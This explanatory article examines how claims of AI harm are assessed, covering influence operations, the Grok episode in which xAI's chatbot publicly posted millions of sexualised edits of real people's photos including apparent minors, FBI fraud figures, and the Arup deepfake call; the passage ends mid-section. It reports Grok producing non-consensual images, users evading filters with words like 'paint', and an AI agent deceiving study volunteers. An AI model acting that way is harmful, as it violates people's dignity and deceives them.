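# Has AI caused visible harm so far? Documented misuse, unsupported allegations and claims of bot campaigns

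## What a claim of AI harm has to show

AI harm is injury, loss or deception that people suffer because of what an AI system did or what somebody did with one. It includes fraud with cloned voices, fake sexual images, faulty automated decisions and covert political campaigns whose operators write their posts with a chatbot. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, has gathered reports of such events since November 2020. It held more than 1,200 entries by October 2025, some of them near misses, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

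Public claims of AI harm can sound alike but differ a good deal in how well they are supported. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints of internet crime that mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million. These came from people reporting particular crimes, although a complaint that mentions AI does not prove that the criminal used it. In August 2026 the social network X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of them posting about American data centers. On the day of the announcement, the public had only the company's word for this, because, as TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* (2026) pointed out, X named no accounts or operators and did not say how many people saw the posts.

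People who think the harms of AI are already plain to see and people who think they are mostly forecast or hype can both find support in the same list of incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) describes a widening divide between researchers who stress existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential, and those who stress risks that have already hurt someone. Li and colleagues reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video. Where a report did not make clear whether anyone had come to harm, they coded the worst case. In one incident a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they recorded it as if the decision had been wrong and the owner had suffered badly for it. That is a sensible way to map risks, but it means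 that not all 499 incidents are proven harms. The data also tend to miss damage that builds up over years, because the databases define an incident as a single event and gradual damage seldom involves one.

### Five questions

A claim of AI harm is easier to assess when it is split into five questions: whether the event happened, whether AI was used, who did it, how many people it reached, and what difference it made.

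In an invented case, a video appears three days before a town votes on closing its swimming pool. In it, the mayor appears to admit that she has already sold the land, which she never said. A forensics lab confirms that the video is a deepfake, an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. After the vote, the local paper reports that a foreign AI campaign swung the result. The video did appear, and somebody did use AI to make it. But the account that posted it was a day old and has since vanished, so nobody can tell whether its owner lived abroad or in the town. The platform's log shows 60 views, several of them from the newsroom, far fewer than the 900-vote margin in favor of closing the pool.

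The paper's story fails on the last three questions. No evidence identifies the culprit, though some may yet turn up. The evidence on reach and on the result points against the story. A good deal of confusion about AI harm comes from failing to distinguish claims nobody has checked from claims somebody checked and found no evidence for.

AI can be present in a harmful event without having caused the harm. CSET's definition, as set out in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, has four elements: an entity, a harm event or issue it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and a consequence of the system's behaviour. CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* gives the example of a child who dials a random number on a phone that contains an AI assistant. The call is expensive, but the assistant had no part in it. By contrast, a hiring tool that discriminates by recommending applicants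 based on their names is directly linked to the harm. Of 82 incidents that CSET's annotators placed in the information and communication sector, 59 met the definition.

To say what difference the AI made, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the AI or without the campaign (the counterfactual). This is usually the hardest part. The FBI notes that people have manipulated video and audio for decades, so a fraudster without voice-cloning software might still have succeeded by imitating someone's voice over a bad phone line.

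### Misuse, malfunction and ordinary use

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to harm or deceive others. Hoffmann limits the term to harm that the system's developer did not intend, and puts tools built to do damage, such as apps that turn photographs of women into nude images, in a separate class of "harm by design". The distinction matters more to a regulator deciding whether to pursue the maker or the user than to somebody who wants to know whether harm occurred. Outsiders often cannot tell which model a culprit used anyway.

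A malfunction can cause harm without anyone intending it, as when a system makes an error or treats one group worse than another. Harm can also come from ordinary use, when the software works as its makers intended but the setting makes the result bad. For example, a companion chatbot may work as designed and still leave a lonely user lonelier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and human autonomy.

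Real cases do not always fit one category. Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in between. The type of harm still affects how one assigns responsibility. Misuse calls for finding a culprit, but a malfunction may not have one, so one asks who built the system, who put it to work and what they should have foreseen. Misuse also tends to hurt bystanders. Li and colleagues found that problems of use caused most of the incidents they studied, and that most of the incidents harmed people other than the system's own user. Neither finding can be used to estimate how common misuse is overall, because incident databases depend on press coverage and, as Hoffmann notes, overrepresent cases that attract attention.

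### Bots, false accounts and campaigns

People often confuse four terms used in claims about online campaigns. A bot is an account run wholly or mostly by software. An inauthentic account is one whose operator hides their identity or purpose, whether software or a person writes the posts. Coordination means that accounts act together by arrangement. Real supporters also do this, and it is not deceptive in itself. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert attempt to sway public opinion or behaviour.

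Inauthentic accounts, bots, coordination and influence operations can each occur without the others. A man who is paid to argue about politics under an invented name has an inauthentic account, but he is not a bot, and if he works alone there is no coordination. An account that automatically posts the temperature every hour is a bot but deceives nobody. Members of a singer's fan club who agree to post the same hashtag at eight o'clock are coordinating, but they use their own names and post by hand. An intelligence officer who slips a forged letter to a newspaper is running an influence operation without a social media account.

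Coordination, automation, deception and the use of AI each need separate evidence. A burst of identical posts at eight o'clock may show coordination, but it does not show that software wrote them or that anyone meant to deceive. A bot also does not need AI in the current sense of the word, since one that posts the weather can run on a few lines of code.

### Country, operator, sponsor

Attribution means identifying who was responsible for an operation. In practice, an investigator may do this at three separate levels: the country the operation came from, the operator (the people or firm that ran it) or the sponsor (whoever ordered or paid for it).

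*What It Takes to Investigate Influence Operations* (Jackson and Smith, 2022) introduces a set of essays by investigators. One, by Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, shows how much the evidence can differ for the country, sponsor and operator behind a campaign. In August 2019 Twitter released 3.6 million tweets from 940 accounts that it linked to the Chinese government. Wallis's team found that some of the accounts had once advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment, then switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. Their stated locations were scattered around the world, but they posted during Beijing's working hours. This suggests they were run from China but doesn't prove it, because Singapore, Manila and Perth keep the same time. The evidence for government sponsorship was Twitter's report that some accounts had used mainland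 internet addresses from which the site was not blocked. Because the government blocks Twitter for the general population, Wallis thought this could indicate official collusion. The team had only a hypothesis about the operator, that a proxy had bought the accounts on the influence-for-hire market and was working for the government.

A foreign operator may have no government backing. Wallis recalls that entrepreneurs in Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia, built Facebook groups and websites about the 2016 American election as a business. Similar groups in Albania, Kosovo and North Macedonia targeted the 2019 Australian election for advertising revenue. Phrases such as "Chinese bots" and "Russian trolls" name only a country, but readers tend to assume that its government sponsored the activity.

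### Volume, reach and impact

An operation's volume, meaning how much its accounts posted, is the easiest thing to report and the least informative. Its reach is how many real people saw the posts, and its impact is what the posts caused, such as a changed belief or vote, a loss, or an injury.

Calculations of potential reach can produce enormous numbers. In another of the essays that Jackson and Smith introduce, João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos uses the example of WhatsApp, whose groups then held at most 256 people. If every member of a full group forwards a message to another full group, it can reach 256 × 256, or about 65,500 people, and a second round of forwarding brings the total to some 16.7 million. These totals hold only if everyone forwards the message, every group is full and no one belongs to two of them. Harpre Ke of Doublethink Lab in Taiwan traced the actual spread of a false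 claim that COVID-19 combined SARS and AIDS, from a Chinese WeChat page to English and Indonesian posts on Facebook. The claim crossed several borders and languages, but few people shared it, and Ke judged its impact to be relatively small.

Impact is easier to establish for some harms than for others. CSET separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which has no material effect or can't be observed directly. Stolen money leaves a bank record, but there is no similar record when a voter changes her mind, and she may not know what changed it.

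Investigators who cannot measure impact often use a proxy instead. *The Breakout Scale*, Ben Nimmo's 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, proposed six categories based on how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. An operation's category depends on how many platforms carry its material and how many communities see it. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. The definitions below follow the 2020 paper, and the examples come from Nimmo's later essay in the collection that Jackson and Smith introduce.

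| Category | Where the material has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that retweet one another and nobody else |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and usually drew no response |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
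| Four | Out of social media and into mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | High-profile individuals, such as celebrities and candidates, amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, unveiling trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the material calls for violence | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had staged |

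The later essay changes the top category somewhat to require a direct effect in the world or a credible risk of one. A vague threat from someone with no evident means of carrying it out would therefore not qualify.

One operation can move up and down the scale. Most videos from Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, stayed in Category Two, retweeted by a cluster of accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures. Then Venezuela's foreign minister shared one of the videos with his 1.7 million followers, which briefly put the operation in Category Five. Nimmo says the scale measures "potential impact". An operation has failed if nobody sees its material, but it may reach millions of people without persuading any of them. Even a Category Six rating shows only that a consequence followed, not how much of it the operation caused.

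*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns meant to go viral but falls short for those that don't aim for wide exposure. The AI company Anthropic reached a similar view in April 2025, after it found clients paying for a service that used its Claude model to run fake personas. Such operators try to build relationships and settle into a community. A persona that slowly won over forty members of a local group would stay in Category One, however strongly it influenced them.

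### Two ways of being wrong

An assessor can believe a false allegation or dismiss a real harm, and different people pay for each mistake.

A false allegation first harms the accused. Jackson and Smith warn that platforms may silence authentic users whose posts an investigator has wrongly attributed to an operation. Governments may sanction the wrong state. An unfounded accusation during an election can shift the debate before the vote or damage trust in the result. Jackson and Smith also cite the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, after which amateur investigators online identified the wrong man as a suspect.

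Dismissing a real harm leaves the victims without help and lets the culprit go on to harm others. Women and girls, who are most of the targets of fake nude images, are the obvious example. This mistake is also harder to notice than believing a false claim, because a harm that nobody recorded is unlikely to be corrected later. The FBI thinks many fraud victims do not realise how much AI was involved, which would make its count too low in at least that respect.

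The amount of proof needed therefore depends on what someone plans to do with the answer. A platform can reasonably take down a fake nude on the word of the woman it depicts. Sanctions against a government need stronger evidence of who sponsored the operation than a matching time zone. If an operation seems to be reaching nobody, investigators can also record its distinguishing features and keep watching, without either believing or dismissing the claim. They did this with Secondary Infektion while it was still in Category Two, and Nimmo says that earlier work made it possible to expose the operation when its leaked trade documents turned up in the 2019 British election campaign.

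## Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. A user would reply to someone's picture, tag Grok and ask it to put the person in a bikini or remove their clothes. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly in the same thread. Most of the people shown in revealing clothing were women, and a small share appeared to be children.

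### How it spread and what xAI restricted

The fullest official report is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. People could use Grok through its own account on X, a chatbot window built into X, or a separate app and website. The account published its images by default, while images made the other two ways stayed private unless the user shared them.

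The account had been able to edit photographs since about April 2025. In July xAI gave it a new model, Grok Imagine, which kept a person's face closer to the original. On 23 and 24 December the company added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button sent users to Grok's separate website, so it is hard to say how much it added to the requests made in public threads, though many press reports blame it for what followed. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

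X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they started investigating on 28 December. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid.

The restrictions reduced the share of the account's images on X that showed people in minimal attire. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European nonprofit, puts that share at about half at the end of December and less than 10% by 13 and 14 January. On the separate app and website, AI Forensics found that Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals on 20 January. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual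 sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June.

### From 20,000 images to three million

The best-known estimate for the episode is three million sexualised images, 23,000 of them of children. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. CCDH extrapolated it from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help sort the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children.

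In a random sample, the share of images of a given kind is a good estimate of their share in the whole. Each sampled image here represents about 231 images (4.62 million divided by 20,000), so 12,995 sampled images represent about 3.0 million and 101 represent about 23,300.

Another random sample of the same size would have given slightly different counts. The count of something rare typically varies by about its square root, which for 101 is 10. Statisticians usually allow for about twice that much in each direction, which gives a range of 81 to 121 images in the sample, or about 18,700 to 28,000 in the whole set. The same reasoning puts the estimate of three million between 2.97 and 3.03 million. Chance could therefore have shifted the estimate for children by about a fifth and the larger estimate by about 1%.

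These margins do not account for images that the classifier put in the wrong category. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95% for its classifier, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that belonged in the category) and recall (the share of images in the category that the classifier flagged). If both were 95%, the wrongly flagged images would balance the missed ones, and the estimate of 65% would stand. But precision of 92% and recall of 98% would give the same score, and the true share would be about 61%, or 2.8 million images. The difference from 65% is about six times the margin for sampling error.

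A small error rate matters more for the rare category. If one in every thousand images had been wrongly placed in it, 20 of its 101 images would be errors. The classification also depends on how old someone looks, and a 17-year-old can be hard to tell from an adult.

CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or if it had certain other sexual features. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would qualify. The definition is reasonable for this episode, since a stranger who edits a woman's picture to put her in a bikini wrongs her whether or not the result is pornographic. But many people who hear "three million sexualised images" will imagine something more explicit than swimwear.

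CCDH also did not say how many of the images lacked the consent of the person shown, as an AFP story carried by SpaceDaily pointed out. Some users edited pictures of themselves, and others may have asked for people who do not exist. Indirect evidence suggests that many of the images were non-consensual. For *Grok Unleashed*, an earlier AI Forensics study, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies the user had not written the original post. However, these percentages describe how people used Grok in general, because only some of the 50,000 posts (about a quarter or more) asked for an image. AI Forensics' later brief describes all 50,000 as requests for images.

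People who consent to one edit of their picture may also not consent to another. Bouchaud found that some teenagers had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for a harmless edit, such as to appear as a ballerina. Men in the comments then asked Grok to sexualise the same pictures. Most of the three million images were probably non-consensual, but nobody has measured the share.

### Why the counts differ

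Three other counts used different methods. Conger and colleagues took 525,000 images that the account had posted in the first week of January, used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud had a Google model describe 20,000 images, and a manual check of 100 gave the same proportions. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, tracked the account for 24 hours, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

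| Count | Period covered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including swimwear | 65%, or about 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images with people in minimal attire | 53%, with no estimate of the total |
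| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

The *Times* count is lower partly because it left out men and covered two fewer days, and partly because it was deliberately conservative. Bouchaud's share is close to CCDH's, but most of the period he studied came before Musk's post set off the surge. He also warned that his collection was not exhaustive and did not use it to estimate a total.

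Converted to hourly rates for comparison with Oh's figure, CCDH's estimate is about 11,400 sexualised images an hour and the *Times* estimate is about 8,300. This is fairly close agreement for groups with different definitions, and it makes a tenfold error very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against smaller errors, because CCDH, the *Times* and Bouchaud all relied on AI classifiers, which may make some of the same mistakes.

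The figures for children agree less well. Bouchaud reported that 2% of the images, about 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes children in ordinary clothes, so it isn't comparable with CCDH's 0.5%, although the two are sometimes compared. Checking those images by hand, he found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, while CCDH's count was 101 from an overall sample of the same size. The dates and definitions differ, so both counts could be correct, but the gap is a reason to treat 23,000 as a rough estimate rather than a minimum.

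Others have overstated the figures when repeating them. The Independent's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X* changed Bouchaud's "minimal attire" to adults and children "with their clothes digitally removed", although some of them may have been wearing swimwear in the original. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, called all three million images non-consensual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, wrote of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH had estimated the number of sexualised images that appeared to show children, using a definition that included swimwear and was not a legal test. At least one account, in the newsletter Indicator, understated a figure by giving Oh's hourly 6,700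 as the total for the whole day, which would make it 24 times too small.

### The people in the pictures

Conger and colleagues describe a woman who wrote "Immediately delete this" on X on 5 January, under a sexualised image of herself. She said she had not given permission. The anonymous lead plaintiff in a class action against xAI says she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and woke the next day to find that Grok had altered it, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

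Some of the accusations concern children. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued, alleging that abusers used one girl's school yearbook and homecoming photographs to make illegal sexual material and spread it online. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes this case and several others. No court has yet ruled on these claims, but unlike the image counts, they give an account of what happened to a particular person.

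X has confirmed that such images appeared on its platform. It told the Canadian commissioner that by 6 March 2026 it had removed 126 posts that users in Canada had reported and that it had identified as child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. This number is far smaller than three million because it includes only posts that users in one country reported and that X judged to belong in those two categories. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar figure for its separate app.

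Nobody knows how many people Grok users targeted. One person can appear in dozens of images, and the 20,000 that Bouchaud collected came from requests by only 8,500 users. Public figures appeared in 6% of them, which suggests most of the people shown were ordinary users or minor influencers. Nobody knows how many people saw the images, either. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January.

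### Why the evidence is stronger than usual

Deepfake abuse is normally hidden. If someone uploads a classmate's photograph to an app and doesn't share the result, nobody else knows. Grok's account, however, posted its images publicly under its own name, so nobody disputed that they existed or that AI had made them, and several groups could collect and count them without xAI's help. Outsiders know much less about the images people made privately in Grok's app during the same weeks.

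The timing also suggests that users would have made fewer of these images without Grok. The surge followed Musk's post within days, and the share of revealing images fell sharply once X introduced restrictions. Some users would surely have made such images elsewhere, since tools for undressing people in photographs existed long before. But it is hard to believe that they would have made anything close to 1.8 million in nine days without a free tool built into a large social network. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because videos take more work than still images.

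### What X and xAI say

The companies said little at first. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" to AFP's request for comment. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account saying "we've identified lapses in safeguards". The post is weak evidence of the company's position, because the account is a chatbot that generates replies to users. Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

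The companies later gave the Canadian commissioner a fuller defence, saying that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around their safeguards, for instance by using innocent-seeming words such as "paint" or "floss" in their requests. X repeated the argument in a public statement in November 2026, adding that it had "acted promptly" to tighten its protections and calling for the prosecution of people who try to make sexual images of children. In July xAI had sued one user it accused of this.

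AI Forensics found that users could get revealing images with simple, direct requests, so they did not need to get around the filters, though some no doubt tried. "Bikini" and "clothing" were among the most common words in the requests it collected. The ban on revealing edits of real people came 17 days after the companies began their own investigation, so "promptly" overstates how quickly they acted.

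### One finding and several open cases

By early December 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner had ruled against the companies, while the main British and European investigations were still open. Regulators open an investigation when they have reason to suspect a breach, but opening one is not evidence that the breach occurred.

In his decision of 11 June 2026, the commissioner found that X and xAI had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes, and that a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate. The companies had argued that responsibility lay with the users, who chose the photographs and wrote the requests, often for "personal" or "artistic" purposes. The commissioner replied that the companies had built and hosted the tool and offered it as part of a business. He considered an image of an identifiable person to be that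 person's personal information even if the image is fake.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's finding did not depend on CCDH's estimate. He took no position on the exact number of images and relied on the public evidence that they existed, which the companies had not denied. X and xAI rejected his conclusions but promised further protections. He classed the complaint as well-founded and unresolved because they had not shown that their new safeguards worked. He cannot fine them or order them to comply, and he asked for both powers in the accompanying news release.

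Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, and has not issued the provisional notice that must come before a decision. It did find that accounts without a verified age could still access some pornography on X, a problem that X then fixed. Ofcom says this was not directly related to the reports about Grok, so it is not a finding on the deepfakes. The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* (2026) explains that Ofcom also cannot pursue xAI over the separate app, because the app has no search function and does not let users share content with one another in a way that would bring it under the Online Safety Act.

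The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised", which is strong language for the start of a case but still a suspicion. On 3 December, Vergnolle treated the outcome as undecided. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. A separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week.

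Some governments acted without waiting for a finding. French authorities began looking into the deepfakes in the first days of the year, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 12 January. In the United States, 35 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia signed a letter to xAI that month. They asked the company to remove the existing images and to let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the DC Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

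In November 2026, two of the signatories, Oregon and Virginia, sued SpaceX, which had become the parent company of both X and xAI in February. The states allege that SpaceX deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users and misled the public about Grok's safety. Chen (2026) reports in *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* that their claims rest on state consumer protection laws. According to Clubic, SpaceX had already put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. Companies have to warn investors about lawsuits they might lose, so the figure is not an admission that the states are right.

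## Fraud: what the FBI's first count of AI complaints measures

Outsiders could count Grok's images because the account posted them in public. Fraud mostly happens in private messages and phone calls, so the main American count, by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, relies on victims to notice that AI was used and report it. The center has taken complaints from the public since 2000. Its report on 2025 came out in April 2026 and was the first with a section on AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

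### The 2025 figures

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (about 2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (about 4.3%) of the losses. The average loss was about $39,900 for a complaint that mentioned AI and $20,300 for one that did not.

Most of the gap in average losses arises because investment fraud, which costs victims far more than other types, is more common among the AI complaints. The gap therefore doesn't mean that AI doubles what a scammer takes. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $117,000 in those that didn't. For all the other listed types together, the averages were about $18,200 and $16,700.

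The FBI's breakdown by type covers 13,496 of the AI complaints and $799 million of their losses. The table shows the types with the largest losses, plus extortion, the second most common type.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses to that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
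| Tech support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the $893 million. In business email compromise, criminals break into or imitate a company's email accounts to get someone to transfer money. The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at only a little over $5 million, although cloned voices get much publicity. A few of the AI complaints concern hacking, including 42 about malware. The FBI did not use the AI label in earlier years, so the figures cannot show a trend.

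### How a complaint enters the count

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and can adjust the crime type or the loss, but the definition does not require evidence that the criminal used AI. The full loss from a complaint labeled AI-related counts toward the AI total, even if a chatbot wrote only one message in a months-long scam.

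The FBI words some of its findings cautiously, referring to investment complaints with a "reported AI-nexus" and romance scams with a "likely" one. Some press coverage dropped this caution. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud".

### What the count misses

The FBI infers that some victims never notice the AI, because the $632 million is far less than the more than $8 billion that investment fraud cost in total. The gap alone cannot show that victims missed the AI, since it would look the same if most of the scammers had not used any.

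People who have worked in the scam industry provide better evidence. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from "romance-baiting" operations. In these scams, workers build a victim's trust through weeks of messages, and senior staff then push the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Most of the interviewees were trafficking survivors. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies.

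Such operations account for a large part of the FBI's total. In 2025 it recorded $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and it says that criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams with forced labour. The 34 insiders were not a random sample, but if their experience is at all typical, criminals used AI in scams that took far more than $632 million from victims who would have seen only fluent messages.

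Other victims never report the crime. The FBI acknowledges this for ransomware and for sextortion (blackmail over sexual images), but its AI section gives no estimate of unreported losses. For fraud as a whole, Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) scaled up the FBI's 2024 figures to at least $119 billion a year, about seven times the reported amount. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Congress that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, or 16 times what they reported to that agency, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Multiplying $893 million by seven or 16 would be guesswork, because people who notice AI in a scam may be more or less likely than other victims to report it.

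### What the count may wrongly include

Some victims may wrongly believe that AI was involved. The FBI describes fake job applicants whose lip movements or coughs do not match the sound in a video interview. The mismatch can be a sign of a deepfake, but a poor connection can also cause it. The report does not estimate how often complainants guess wrong.

Some scams advertise AI without using it. A website may promise that its "AI trading robot" will double an investor's money when it has no robot and keeps the deposit. A complaint about it would mention AI and so meet the FBI's definition. The AI section does not show how many such complaints there were. If these scams caused a quarter of the investment losses, they would account for $158 million, or 18% of the AI total.

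The label could also cover disputes that are not scams. For example, someone who accused an AI company of copying their work would meet the definition. Only 63 of the AI complaints concern intellectual property and counterfeiting, but they account for $10.1 million in losses, 38% of all reported losses in that category.

SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". Scammers probably did take more than that with some help from AI, given how routinely the insiders used ChatGPT, but the amount they would not have taken without it may well be smaller.

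### What scammers would have taken without AI

Investment fraud was growing quickly before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. According to the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*, reported losses rose from $1.5 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2022. They then grew by a little under 40% a year, to $8.6 billion in 2025. AI may have driven some of that later growth.

Gressel and colleagues also compared AI and human operators by having 22 volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with one of each for a week. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human four (18%). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

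The sample is small, and no one was asked for money. The two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. Real operations still depend on people. Insiders said that trafficked workers cost less than full automation and senior staff handle the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums.

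Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that scam operations linked to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for others. According to Investment Executive, it identified the first group by looking for known scammers who had bought AI tools through blockchain payments. The comparison group would therefore include scammers who used free AI tools or paid for them in other ways.

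The operations linked to AI also received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. They had about nine times as many transfers but only 4.5 times the revenue, which suggests that each transfer was smaller on average. AI may have helped these groups reach more people, but it is just as possible that the groups buying AI tools were already large. OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), another AI-written entry in its incident monitor, left out the comparison group and attributed $14 billion in losses to AI-assisted impersonation.

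Phishing experiments can avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets which email. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites a 2024 test by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in emails that AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. A click does not necessarily lead to a financial loss. Human experts did about as well as AI, so AI's advantage over them is the lower cost of tailoring emails to thousands of people.

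AI has probably increased what scammers take, especially by letting them work in languages they do not speak. None of these studies shows how much of the $893 million in losses would have been avoided without AI. It was probably much less than the full amount, since the same kinds of scam were thriving before 2023.

### The Arup video call

The evidence is much better for one fraud in January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. The Hong Kong government said in a statement that the fraud began with a phishing email from someone who posed as the chief financial officer in Britain and invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Police received a report on 29 January, after the employee had made 15 transfers, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

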